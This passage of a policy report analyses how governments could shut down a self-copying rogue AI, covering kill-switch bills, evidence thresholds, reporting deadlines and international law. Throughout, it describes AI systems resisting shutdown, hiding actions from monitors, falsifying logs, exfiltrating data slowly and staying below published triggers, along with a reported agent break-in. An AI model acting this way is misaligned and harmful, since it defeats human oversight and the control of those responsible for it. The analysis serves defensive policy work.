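None of these exercises measured how fast a government would act in a real crisis, because the organizers set the timeline. They are better evidence of what causes delay, such as the lack of an agreed threshold in the European exercises. Players wanted to contact rivals as well as allies. China came up in nearly all of the exercises, and when contact failed, players had usually lacked a channel or anything to offer.

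The players' willingness to use drastic measures is harder to interpret. Someone who shuts down the world's servers in a game does not have to face the relatives of hospital patients harmed by the outage, or risk losing an election. Real leaders might hesitate longer, or act sooner out of fear.

### The assumptions behind the stories

Scenario writers decide how capable the AI is, what it wants and how far it has spread, and these choices can determine much of the outcome. By the second turn, RAND's players were already in situation (c), with copies on unknown machines in many countries. Their judgment that an effective response might be nearly impossible follows largely from that premise. Players who learned of the AI while it was still in one data center might have been more hopeful.

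In *AI 2027*, one American company leads the race by a wide margin, and in one of the two endings it discovers that its best model is misaligned and shuts it down. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes that ending and puts two rivals only a month behind the leader. A company with so small a lead would have a stronger reason to keep its model running, so players who started from the new story might well choose differently.

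Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, objects that news media treat such scenarios as evidence of a threat, as they have for thirty years in debates about cybersecurity. The objection is fair, because an exercise cannot show how likely its scenario is. Smith and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They emphasized loss of control because its effects could be very large, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how it would happen. The objection weakens the findings about missing plans and contacts less, because such plans and contacts would be just as useful against criminals or a hostile state.

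RAND plans to rerun the scenario with some conditions changed, for example by letting players identify the attacker quickly. This could be more informative than a new scenario. If players who knew from the start that they faced a rogue AI still hesitated to call Beijing, identifying the attacker faster would not be enough.

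## Legal texts: who may order a shutdown, and on what evidence

RAND's players doubted that the US government could shut down the systems most at risk, even if it had the legal power. The government mostly lacks that power, though several bills would grant it. The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

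### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The bill applies only to companies that meet all of its tests. The company must operate an AI system, or a product containing one, whose development used more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices. It must offer that system to others, for example through a hosted service. Together with its affiliates, it must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. A company that spent $1 billion developing a model but earned $100 million from it would therefore be exempt.

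The $100 million spending test could miss a model that fits on one server, which could spread more easily than a bigger one. At an assumed $2 an hour per chip, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, enough for 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations on chips that manage 10¹⁵ a second. The trillion-weight model in the earlier estimate fits on one server and took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a thirtieth as many, which would cost about $3 million. Experiments and failed runs would add to the bill, but the total could still fall far short of $100 million.

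The Secretary of Homeland Security could narrow this gap, because the bill requires the Secretary to update the definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary would have to consider, among other things, how developers make their weights available. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would stay exempt regardless of any update.

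### What counts as an incident

The government could act only after a "covered incident", which means any of the following outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is deliberately attacking a system to find its faults):

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
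- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It enters a "loss-of-control scenario", which means that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill gives serious examples of the last kind, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gets access to its own weights without permission. But its general wording is much broader than the researchers' definitions of loss of control, because it requires neither potentially catastrophic consequences nor difficulty in regaining control. A shopping agent that kept ordering goods after its owner told it to stop could arguably meet it.

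Because of the bill's exception for testing, the attack on Hugging Face that prompted the bill might not have counted as an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which agents on the open internet have left. But the exception also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, so OpenAI could reasonably answer that the attack fell under that term. An amendment that ended the exception once a system reached machines outside the test would settle the question.

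### The order, the appeal and the fines

The Secretary would decide whether an incident had occurred, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could block an order. The order could require the company to stop the model from producing output, cut off some or all users, or shut the system down. It would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

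Some supporters describe a wider power than the bill grants. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation writes of acting when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill allows an order only after an incident has happened, and credible risk matters only for its rules on what companies must be technically able to do. The difference may be small in practice, because a system that hides an action from a monitor has already caused an incident, even if nobody is hurt.

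After an order, the company would have to save the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. CISA would check this through audits, remote data or inspections. Saving the weights helps investigators, but it also means a copy would always remain.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in effect. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. It also sets no date on which an order lapses.

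Violations could cost up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The larger fine would quickly ruin the smallest covered company, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI. A company earning $30 billion a year takes in about $82 million a day and could pay the fine with a quarter of that. Fines would also require notice and a chance for a hearing. In an emergency, the Attorney General's power under the bill to go straight to a federal court would probably matter more.

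An order under the bill binds only the covered company, and this is the greatest limit on the bill's usefulness against a spreading AI. In Brown University's hypothetical case, a mid-sized firm runs a licensed model on rented machines. The Secretary could give an order to the developer, but the developer has no control over those machines. The firm would probably earn too little for the bill to cover it, and the building's operator only rents out space. The bill is better suited to situation (a), where one company can stop every copy but is reluctant to lose the revenue.

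The bill is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-ranking post on November 18, wants a vote before the new Congress begins in January, when unfinished bills expire. If the bill became law at the end of December, the first rules would be due around the end of March 2027.

### Other bills and the rules already in force

The AI Emergency Button Act, a US Senate bill, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and leave control of the switch with the companies. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to fast-track the bill on September 16 through a procedure that one senator can stop, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill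 switch into software for analyzing prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because another study could cause delay. The Senate did not vote on the bill itself.

*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported a day earlier that senators expected none of their AI bills to advance. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. In the House, three members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, which included emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger".

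California may act before Congress does. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), signed by Governor Gavin Newsom on September 18, cites AI agents that worked together to defeat companies' security measures. It also states that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California, so a state law would reach much of the industry. According to MyNewsLA's *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances ‘Kill Switch’* (2026), the order tells a state agency to speed up new oversight laws and could lead to a required kill switch. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that this revives part of a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

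On November 18 the state published recommendations, including one for authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The governor-elect has promised to work on them with the legislature from January, according to the Bureau of AI blog post *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. The Act scheduled these powers to begin in August 2026. They concern whether a company may offer a model on the European market, so they are poorly suited to stopping copies that spread without anyone offering them. The Commission may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider before making a request, which suits a compliance dispute better than an emergency.

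China's general emergency law divides emergency management into prevention, warning, response and recovery. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how officials have extended this system to AI. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September sort incidents at generative AI services into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend that the companies running these services monitor for incidents and respond quickly.

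China therefore has an established chain of command that the United States lacks for AI. But Zhang and colleagues find that existing rules mostly address harmful content and security, and that preparations for catastrophic risks remain underdeveloped. The guidelines are meant to guide companies, so they don't settle which official would stop a model if the company objected.

| Text | Who could order a stop | Trigger | Status on December 5, 2026 |
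|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company itself | The company's judgment | Blocked in the Senate on September 16 |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal government, details open | "Serious and immediate danger" | Outline |
| California's recommendations | State government, details open | An emergency | Awaiting the legislature |
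| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | When "necessary and appropriate" | Law |
| China's guidelines for generative AI | Companies act themselves | Four levels of severity | Guidance in use |

Britain's government has declined to create a kill switch at all.

### What American officials could do today

The nearest thing to a government-ordered shutdown of a leading model came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the department acted after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*. The department lifted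 the controls later that month.

This episode shows that Washington can take a commercial model offline quickly if the company obeys. It also shows how imprecise a law can be when it is used for something it wasn't written for, because a rule about foreigners cut off Americans too. Export controls restrict who may use a model, so they would do little to stop copies running on stolen or rented machines.

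Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an escaped AI's power fast enough if they had to do so tomorrow. They describe the legal authority for forced network disconnection as "ill-suited, untested, or both".

Colgan and colleagues expect officials to go to court instead, at the fourth of their six steps. A court order has an advantage over a power cut because it is addressed to the data center's operator, who can turn off the servers whether they run on the grid or on generators, and because judges already have the authority to issue one. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order normally lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it.

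But officials would first have to find the building, choose a legal claim and show a judge convincing evidence. An American order would also have little effect on an operator abroad. The PlugX cleanup needed nine warrants and several months, although investigators knew which machines to clean and the owners were victims who had no reason to resist.

The AI Kill Switch Act might help most here, because it would give the Attorney General a ready-made legal claim against a covered company. Colgan and colleagues still consider current proposals insufficient, because the proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

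### What a decision-maker would see

A judge or cabinet secretary would usually have to rely on a company's incident report, extracts from its logs, alerts from its monitors and perhaps complaints from victims, rather than seeing the AI itself. Much of this evidence would come from machines that the AI had been running on, so the AI might be able to falsify it. The agent in Brown's invented case does this, and METR found real agents doing it on a small scale.

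An AI or a human rival could also plant false evidence that a harmless system had escaped, and officials who acted on it would shut down a service that defenders might need. Officials would learn about the bill's third kind of incident, attempts to hide from a monitor, mainly when the attempts failed, so they would tend to hear about the less skillful systems.

The best evidence would therefore come from outside the AI's reach. An internet provider can measure how much data leaves a building, and a terabyte leaving at an odd hour would be hard to miss, though an AI could send it slowly in small pieces. Victims also have their own logs. In July, a match between two companies' records linked OpenAI's agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. A court could reasonably require two such independent sources before a drastic order, but one would be enough for a minor, reversible step.

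### Reporting deadlines

The evidence officials can weigh depends partly on how soon developers must report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can choose to follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

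The table compares these deadlines with the earlier illustration, in which copies double every day. It starts from a single copy.

| Rule | Deadline | Copies by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, imminent danger to people | 24 hours | 2 |
| EU code, critical infrastructure | 2 days | 4 |
| New York | 72 hours | 8 |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 32 |
| California, other critical incidents | 15 days | 32,768 |
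| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | 32,768 |

The doubling time is invented, but the real events of July were also fast. Agents gained administrator-level access at Hugging Face in under thirteen hours. The time limit in the AI Kill Switch Act starts only when the company becomes aware of an incident, and OpenAI took more than a week to become aware of this one.

The 15-day rules allow time for a full report, which is useful for learning from incidents but is not meant as an alarm. California's 24-hour rule is closer to one, but it applies only when people are in danger, and an AI that is quietly copying itself may not hurt anyone in its first week. Lawmakers could also require a short first notice within an hour or two of discovering any sign that a model has run outside its operator's machines. This notice could follow the EU code, which does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing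 and so gives companies one less reason to wait for their lawyers.

Congress could also weaken the state rules. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on oversight of advanced AI, would bar states from imposing new incident-reporting obligations. Under a revised summary from November 19, states could keep stricter laws, according to Broadband Breakfast, but the sponsors have not yet published the revised text.

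### How sure officials need to be

Once a report arrives, officials need to know how sure they must be before they order a measure. Simple cost-benefit reasoning provides this evidentiary threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is true, *L* the loss if a real rogue AI goes unstopped, *e* the chance that the measure prevents that loss, and *C* the measure's cost.

If officials do nothing, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If they act, it is *p* × (1 − *e*) × *L*, plus *C*. Acting is better when *p* × *e* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when

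*p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a rogue AI would do $2,000 billion of damage. A partial internet cut costs $50 billion and has a 30 percent chance of working. Officials should order it if *p*, the probability that the rogue AI is real, is above 50 / (0.3 × 2,000), or about 8 percent. Isolating one data center costs $0.1 billion and has an 80 percent chance of working, so the threshold is 0.1 / (0.8 × 2,000), or about 0.006 percent. The threshold for cutting the internet is over a thousand times higher than the threshold for isolating the data center.

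The AI Kill Switch Act uses the same trigger for every measure, from suspending one account to a full shutdown, and specifies no level of certainty. Its proportionality requirement allows a sliding scale, but the Secretary would have to create one. If the rules set different levels of certainty for different measures, companies and courts would know what to expect.

Among other things, the formula leaves out the other measures available. If officials first isolate the data center, with an 80 percent chance of success, cutting the internet can help only in the remaining 20 percent of cases. If the cut still has a 30 percent chance of working in those cases, the threshold for ordering it rises from 8 percent to 50 / (0.3 × 0.2 × 2,000), or about 42 percent. Officials should therefore have to show that an expensive measure is better than the best cheaper one, not just better than doing nothing.

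Officials can also wait for better evidence. If they think the alarm has a 10 percent chance of being true, the expected gain from cutting the internet now is 0.1 × 0.3 × 2,000 − 50, or $10 billion. If one day of investigation would settle the question, they could wait and make the cut only if the alarm proved true. Even if the delay reduced the cut's chance of working from 30 to 20 percent, the expected gain would be 0.1 × (0.2 × 2,000 − 50), or $35 billion. Waiting would be better unless that chance fell below 7.5 percent. If the alarm had a 50 percent chance of being true, waiting would be better only if the cut's chance of working stayed above 27.5 percent. Waiting therefore makes more sense when an alarm is doubtful, but this assumes that a day's investigation can find the truth, which an AI that fakes logs would try to prevent.

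The estimate of *L* matters even more. If the possible damage were ten times greater, the threshold for the internet cut would fall from 8 percent to 0.8 percent. If officials counted human extinction as a nearly infinite loss, almost any suspicion would justify almost any measure. Whoever chooses *L* can therefore decide the result in advance, and may have political reasons to prefer a high or low figure.

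Very low thresholds cause other problems. At 0.006 percent, or about one in 16,000, officials could shut down thousands of innocent data centers for each guilty one and still break even under the formula. Long before that, companies would stop reporting and the public would stop believing the warnings. The formula also adds up gains and losses in money without accounting for who bears the losses. The families in Afghanistan whose children died during the 2025 shutdown got none of whatever benefit the Taliban expected from it.

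### Fixed triggers on stock exchanges

Some financial rules take effect at a set number, so no official has to be certain whether a panic is justified before trading stops. American exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent. At 20 percent they stop trading for the day. The rule halted trading four times in March 2020.

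This works because everyone can see the index, updated by the second, and an unnecessary fifteen-minute pause does little harm. But the thresholds are hard to choose. In January 2016 China introduced trading halts at 5 and 7 percent, and on two of the first four trading days the market fell through both. Regulators suspended the system that week, after critics argued that traders had rushed to sell before the next halt.

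No comparable numerical threshold exists for a rogue AI. Bureau of AI criticizes both California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" for relying on judgment instead of measurement, and it suggests concrete signals, such as a model acting outside its test environment. An automatic rule based on such signals makes sense for brief steps that cause little disruption, as in OpenAI's thirty-minute rule. For larger measures, a published threshold would have a worse flaw than it has on an exchange, because an AI could read it and stay just below it.

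Human judgment seems unavoidable above that level, but one person need not exercise it alone. A law could require the decision-maker to consult an independent panel first, much as the head of the World Health Organization consults an expert committee before declaring an international health emergency.

### Abuse, politics and vague wording

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, October 2026) objects that the proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. The objection fits California's recommendations and the SAFE AI Act outline well. It is only partly fair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which names the decision-maker, lists the possible orders and defines the incidents. That Act's main weakness is its definition of a loss-of-control scenario, because an official looking for a reason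 to act against a company could probably find an unintended goal somewhere in the company's logs.

The president can also dismiss the Secretary of Homeland Security at will. An administration in a dispute with an AI company could threaten it with a shutdown, and the threat might work even if no order followed. A friendly administration could spare a company that deserved an order. Public opinion could add pressure to act on weak evidence. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten American adults see at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half want to pause its development.

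The bill offers some protection, since orders must be proportionate, the Secretary must report each one to Congress, and the company can go to court. Supporters can also point out that the government already has a cruder power and has used it. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. By comparison, a statute that defines incidents and allows appeals could restrain officials as much as it empowers them. But the bill doesn't stop officials from using export law for this purpose, which weakens the argument.

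Kennedy's approach goes further by giving the government no control over shutdowns. That removes the risk of political shutdowns but relies on companies to act against their own interests, and Vermeer doubts they would.

The House bill's revenue and spending tests partly answer Paul's worry about doctors, because they would exempt almost every maker of medical software. But a prescription tool built on a covered model would stop working if the model were shut down. The bill would direct the Secretary to consider this risk when writing the rules, and to consider requiring companies to be able to move users to a backup system or an earlier version. That provision deserves more attention than it has had, because a shutdown that does less harm is easier to order and less useful as a threat.

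Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the concern that a capable model might resist shutdown by copying itself, hiding its motives or disabling the switch. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI replies, in effect, that this is a reason to require the switch early, since no law now guarantees that companies can shut down their own models. A required switch would help while a company still controls every copy, but would do little afterward.

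Shutdown orders could lapse after 14 days, like a temporary restraining order, unless a judge renewed them on fresh evidence. This would answer much of the concern about abuse, because the government would have to keep proving its case and would find it harder to keep an order in place merely because it was convenient. The deadline would carry some risk against a real rogue AI, because dormant copies produce no fresh evidence. For at least the first few months, a judge would need to accept an incomplete search as grounds for renewal.

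## Theory: what happens when only some states act

A shutdown order binds people and companies in the country that issues it, so even if all of them obey, copies abroad keep running. Suppose 1,000 copies of a rogue AI exist, 950 of them in states that cooperate. Those states remove every copy on their territory within a day, but the other 50 keep spreading. If their number doubles every two days, there will be 1,000 copies again about 8.6 days after the removal began.

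### How much time partial action buys

The delay follows the same formula as for an incomplete cleanup, here 2 × log₂(1/0.05), but the 0.05 is now the share of copies outside the cooperating states. Those states cannot reduce this share by working harder, because it shrinks only if another state decides to act.

| Share of copies in cooperating states | Days to recover, doubling every day | Doubling every two days | Doubling every week |
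|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 95 percent | 4.3 | 8.6 | 30 |
| 99 percent | 6.6 | 13.3 | 47 |
| 99.9 percent | 10 | 19.9 | 70 |

With copies doubling every two days, raising the cooperating share from 50 to 51 percent gains about an hour and a half, while raising it from 98 to 99 percent gains two days. The last states to join therefore matter most, which gives them bargaining power.

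The formula assumes a constant doubling time and a spare machine for every new copy. If the cooperating states keep the AI out after the removal, all the new copies have to fit on machines in the other states.

Suppose those states have suitable machines for only 200 copies. At full speed the AI would grow from 50 copies to 200 in four days and then stop. More realistically, growth would slow as free machines became scarce. If the growth rate fell in proportion to the machines still free, the AI would reach 180 copies after about nine and a half days. It would never get back to 1,000, so it would be contained but not eradicated.

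Such a low ceiling is hard to achieve by controlling chips alone. The world's AI compute equaled 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At ten chips per copy, 1,000 copies need 10,000 chips, or 0.06 percent of that total. States with just 1 percent of the world's compute could in principle host 17,000 copies.

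But most chips are busy, and their owners defend them. If the AI could get only one chip in a hundred, states with 5 percent of the world's compute could host about 855 copies, and states with 1 percent about 171. The limit depends on how well companies in those states protect their machines, which they have reason to do even if their governments refuse to cooperate. The limit would be much higher for a model small enough to run on gaming computers.

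### Best effort, total effort and weakest link

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it, and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Scott Barrett sorted global public goods by whose effort they depend on. Some need only the best effort of a single state or a small group, such as a missile system to divert an asteroid. Others depend on the total effort of all states, such as the repair of the ozone layer, or on the states that contribute least, the "weakest links", such as the eradication of polio. These examples come from Anomaly's 2009 review of the book, also titled *Why Cooperate?*.

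In situation (a), where one willing operator runs every copy, stopping the AI takes a single effort, as diverting an asteroid does. But any state with suitable rockets could divert an asteroid, whereas only the operator or a government with power over it can switch off the machines. If both refuse, no other state can stop the AI without sabotage or force.

In situation (b), with copies at a few known sites, stopping the AI is a weakest-link problem among the states that host those sites. Other states' efforts hardly matter unless they can pressure a host that refuses to act.

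In situation (c), with copies on unknown machines in many countries, the effect of partial action depends on the goal. Slowing the AI depends on total effort, because every state that joins lengthens the delay and may lower the ceiling. Eradication is a pure weakest-link problem, because it fails if any one state fails. Even if each of the 193 members of the United Nations had an independent 99 percent chance of removing every copy on its territory, the chance that all of them would succeed is only about 14 percent. Some parts of the response still need only one good effort. For example, one state could work out how to recognize the AI's traffic and tell the others.

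A weak-link state may want to act but lack the means. Anomaly notes that weakest-link goods give each state a reason to help others develop and stay stable, since a failed state can defeat everyone's effort. In the case of a rogue AI, this supports training and equipping other countries' security teams before a crisis.

### Why a state might hold out

A state that cuts its own connections loses money and perhaps lives, while most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose the invented rogue AI from earlier would do $2,000 billion of damage, and one state would suffer 1 percent of it, or $20 billion. If that state's participation raised the chance of stopping the AI by 30 percentage points, the expected gain would be $600 billion for the world but only $6 billion for the state. If disconnecting cost it $10 billion, it would refuse. Other states could pay the difference and still gain far more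 than they paid, but they would have to agree on a price within days, with a government that knows how much its consent is worth to them.

A threat to human survival should change this calculation, because no state could expect to escape the damage. But governments would have to believe in the threat, and each might judge the evidence differently.

A government might also want to keep the AI. If copies of a model that cost a rival billions of dollars were running on its territory, it could see them as a free source of research, software or ways into the rival's networks. States with little advanced AI of their own would have the most to gain, but they might be unable to control a system that had already escaped from its developer. No government is known to have sheltered a rogue AI, so this incentive is theoretical.

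Even a government worried about rogue AI could refuse a request to close a data center if it feared the request was a pretext. If Washington made such a request to Beijing, much of the evidence might come from an American company's logs, which Beijing could not check. Chinese officials would also notice that the closure helped American competitors. Washington would have the same doubts about a request from Beijing. States might ease this fear by closing comparable sites together and letting each other's inspectors watch, but agreeing on which sites are comparable and sending inspectors would take time.

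States that trust the evidence may still doubt that others will act. Suppose a state loses 10 units of value by disconnecting and gains 50 if the AI is eradicated, which happens only if 20 other states disconnect too. Disconnecting makes sense if the chance that all 20 will do so is above 10/50, or 20 percent. If each is independently 90 percent likely to disconnect, that chance is only 12 percent (0.9²⁰), so the state stays connected. If each is slightly more likely to do so, at 95 percent, the chance that all 20 will is 36 percent, and the state disconnects.

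This is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of failed cooperation, in which each player does better by not cooperating whatever the others do. When players face that dilemma only once, with no central authority over them, they fail to achieve the collective good (Barrett 1999). In the disconnection example, a state that expects everyone else to act is better off acting too, so the danger is that each waits for the others. But if a state would rather shelter the AI even when everyone else acts, reassuring it that they will act will not help.

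The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, dealt with both problems. It imposed trade sanctions on states that stayed out, but only after enough countries had signed. Anomaly reports that this discouraged free riding and reassured those who joined. It adds that cheap substitutes for the banned chemicals made agreement easier. There is no cheap substitute for a country's internet connection. Trade sanctions would also work too slowly in an emergency, unless states had agreed on them beforehand and the threat alone was enough.

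### The case that a few countries are enough

The strongest objection to this argument is that states are far from equal. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from the research group Epoch AI, 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* shows that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A handful of friendly states also make the advanced chips and host the operators of the internet's root servers.

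On this view, the United States could handle situation (a) alone whenever the operator was American, and often situation (b) too. The US government can order an American cloud company to switch off a customer's machines, and the company can probably do so even in its buildings abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that many customers rent access remotely, so a machine's location does not show who uses it. This would often help American officials in an emergency, since a foreign customer's rogue agent might well be running in Virginia. The incidents of 2026 support the objection, because no foreign government had to act to end any of them.

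The objection is convincing for situation (a) and for many cases in situation (b). It fails in (b) if even one site is in a country that refuses to cooperate and belongs to a company beyond American reach. Concentration helps much less in (c). If copies were distributed like the world's AI compute, the United States could remove 72 percent of them, and at a two-day doubling time the AI would recover in 3.7 days. With China's help, recovery would take 4.9 days. Shutting down American companies' sites abroad would lengthen both delays somewhat, but an AI that expected a shutdown would avoid American machines.

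The compute outside American control is also large in absolute terms. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. Restricting new chips would mainly limit further growth in China's compute. Chinese production could not quickly make up for the lost imports, since Epoch AI expects Huawei, a leading Chinese chip maker, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. But an AI that needs only thousands of chips could run for years on those already installed.

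Concentration also makes the United States the only state whose participation is essential. If every other country removed its copies and the United States did not, the AI would recover in less than a day.

### Disconnecting at home

Gruetzemacher writes that containing an AI that has entrenched itself globally will require states to either coordinate or violate other nations' sovereignty. International law leaves states much freer on their own territory. Schmitt and Watts, who write on the law of cyber operations, note that a state may block or limit access to computer infrastructure by people and companies abroad.

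The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, is more specific. Article 34 lets member states cut off private communications that appear dangerous to their security. Article 35 lets a state suspend its international service entirely or in part, including traffic that only passes through. Germany could therefore stop messages between two other countries from crossing its territory. Article 36 protects states from users' claims for damages.

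A state that suspends service under Article 35 must immediately notify every other member through the ITU's Secretary-General. The article has no exception for secrecy, although Article 34 has one for stopping a private telegram. It would be hard to hide a notice to nearly every government from an AI that reads officials' messages, but the state only has to give notice of the suspension, so it could cut service first and notify the others immediately afterward. Article 40 requires services to give absolute priority to communications that concern safety of life, which supports keeping emergency lines open during a cut.

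### Entering machines in another country

Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks international law just by entering a computer abroad without permission. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, describes three groups of states:

- France and the African Union, which represents 55 states, treat any unauthorized access as a violation of sovereignty.
- Most Western states, and the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential guide by international experts, require physical damage, a loss of function, or interference with a government's own tasks.
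- Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate binding rule online, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position.

*Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber* defends the view closest to Britain's, that sovereignty is a guiding principle for states rather than a rule an intrusion can break. If a program hunting a rogue AI deleted it from a foreign server but left the server working, France would see a violation and Britain probably would not. Under the *Tallinn Manual*'s test, the answer might depend on whether the server's owner lost anything useful.

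Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving toward the French view, partly because states want to protect their own AI from theft. By January 2026, there were nearly 130 initiatives across more than 50 countries to build AI free of foreign control. If governments make unauthorized access unlawful to protect their models' weights, they will also make it harder to enter foreign machines in an emergency.

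### The host state's duty to act

The International Court of Justice held in the *Corfu Channel* case that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, from a cyber defense center accredited by NATO, lists Germany, France, Japan and Australia among the states that consider this duty binding online. Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand have described it as a voluntary norm. Even where the duty is binding, it requires only reasonable efforts within a state's means, not success.

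The duty fits a rogue AI imperfectly. Some states describe it as a duty to stop "internationally wrongful acts". Only states can commit these, and an AI that nobody controls does not act for any state. Costa Rica's position fits better because it includes a duty to prevent serious cross-border harm whatever its source. Denmark and the Czech Republic require significant harm, so a host state might have no duty to remove a copy that was only hiding. The duty also applies only if the host knows about the AI, so an early, well-documented warning would matter legally as well as practically.

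If a host state breaches the duty, the injured state may be able to take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the host comply. The general rules are in the UN International Law Commission's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (Centre for International Law, 2001). Countermeasures must be proportionate and are available only against a state that has itself broken the law.

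Lawyers disagree about whether a stronger state may take countermeasures on behalf of a victim state. Estonia's president argued for this in 2019, France rejects it, and most of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts opposed it. If it is not allowed, a small country attacked by copies of the AI running abroad could take countermeasures only with its own capabilities.

### The plea of necessity

Necessity is the most promising legal ground for acting against copies in a country that has done nothing wrong, because it does not require anyone to be at fault. Under Article 25 of the 2001 articles, a state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, if doing so does not seriously harm other states' essential interests, and if the state did not contribute to the situation. CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity* notes that a state can invoke necessity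 against threats from non-state actors. Norway has said that necessity might justify disrupting a harmful operation on another country's infrastructure.

Lahmann (2023), in *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies*, tests the plea on an invented case. Malicious software is about to burst a Norwegian gas pipeline, and Norway traces it to a server near Moscow whose owner it cannot identify. Lahmann would normally expect Norway to contact Russia before destroying the server, unless that would be useless or make matters worse. A state that had followed a prepared plan, moving from milder to harsher measures, should get the benefit of the doubt afterward, which gives states a legal reason to plan ahead as well as the practical ones.

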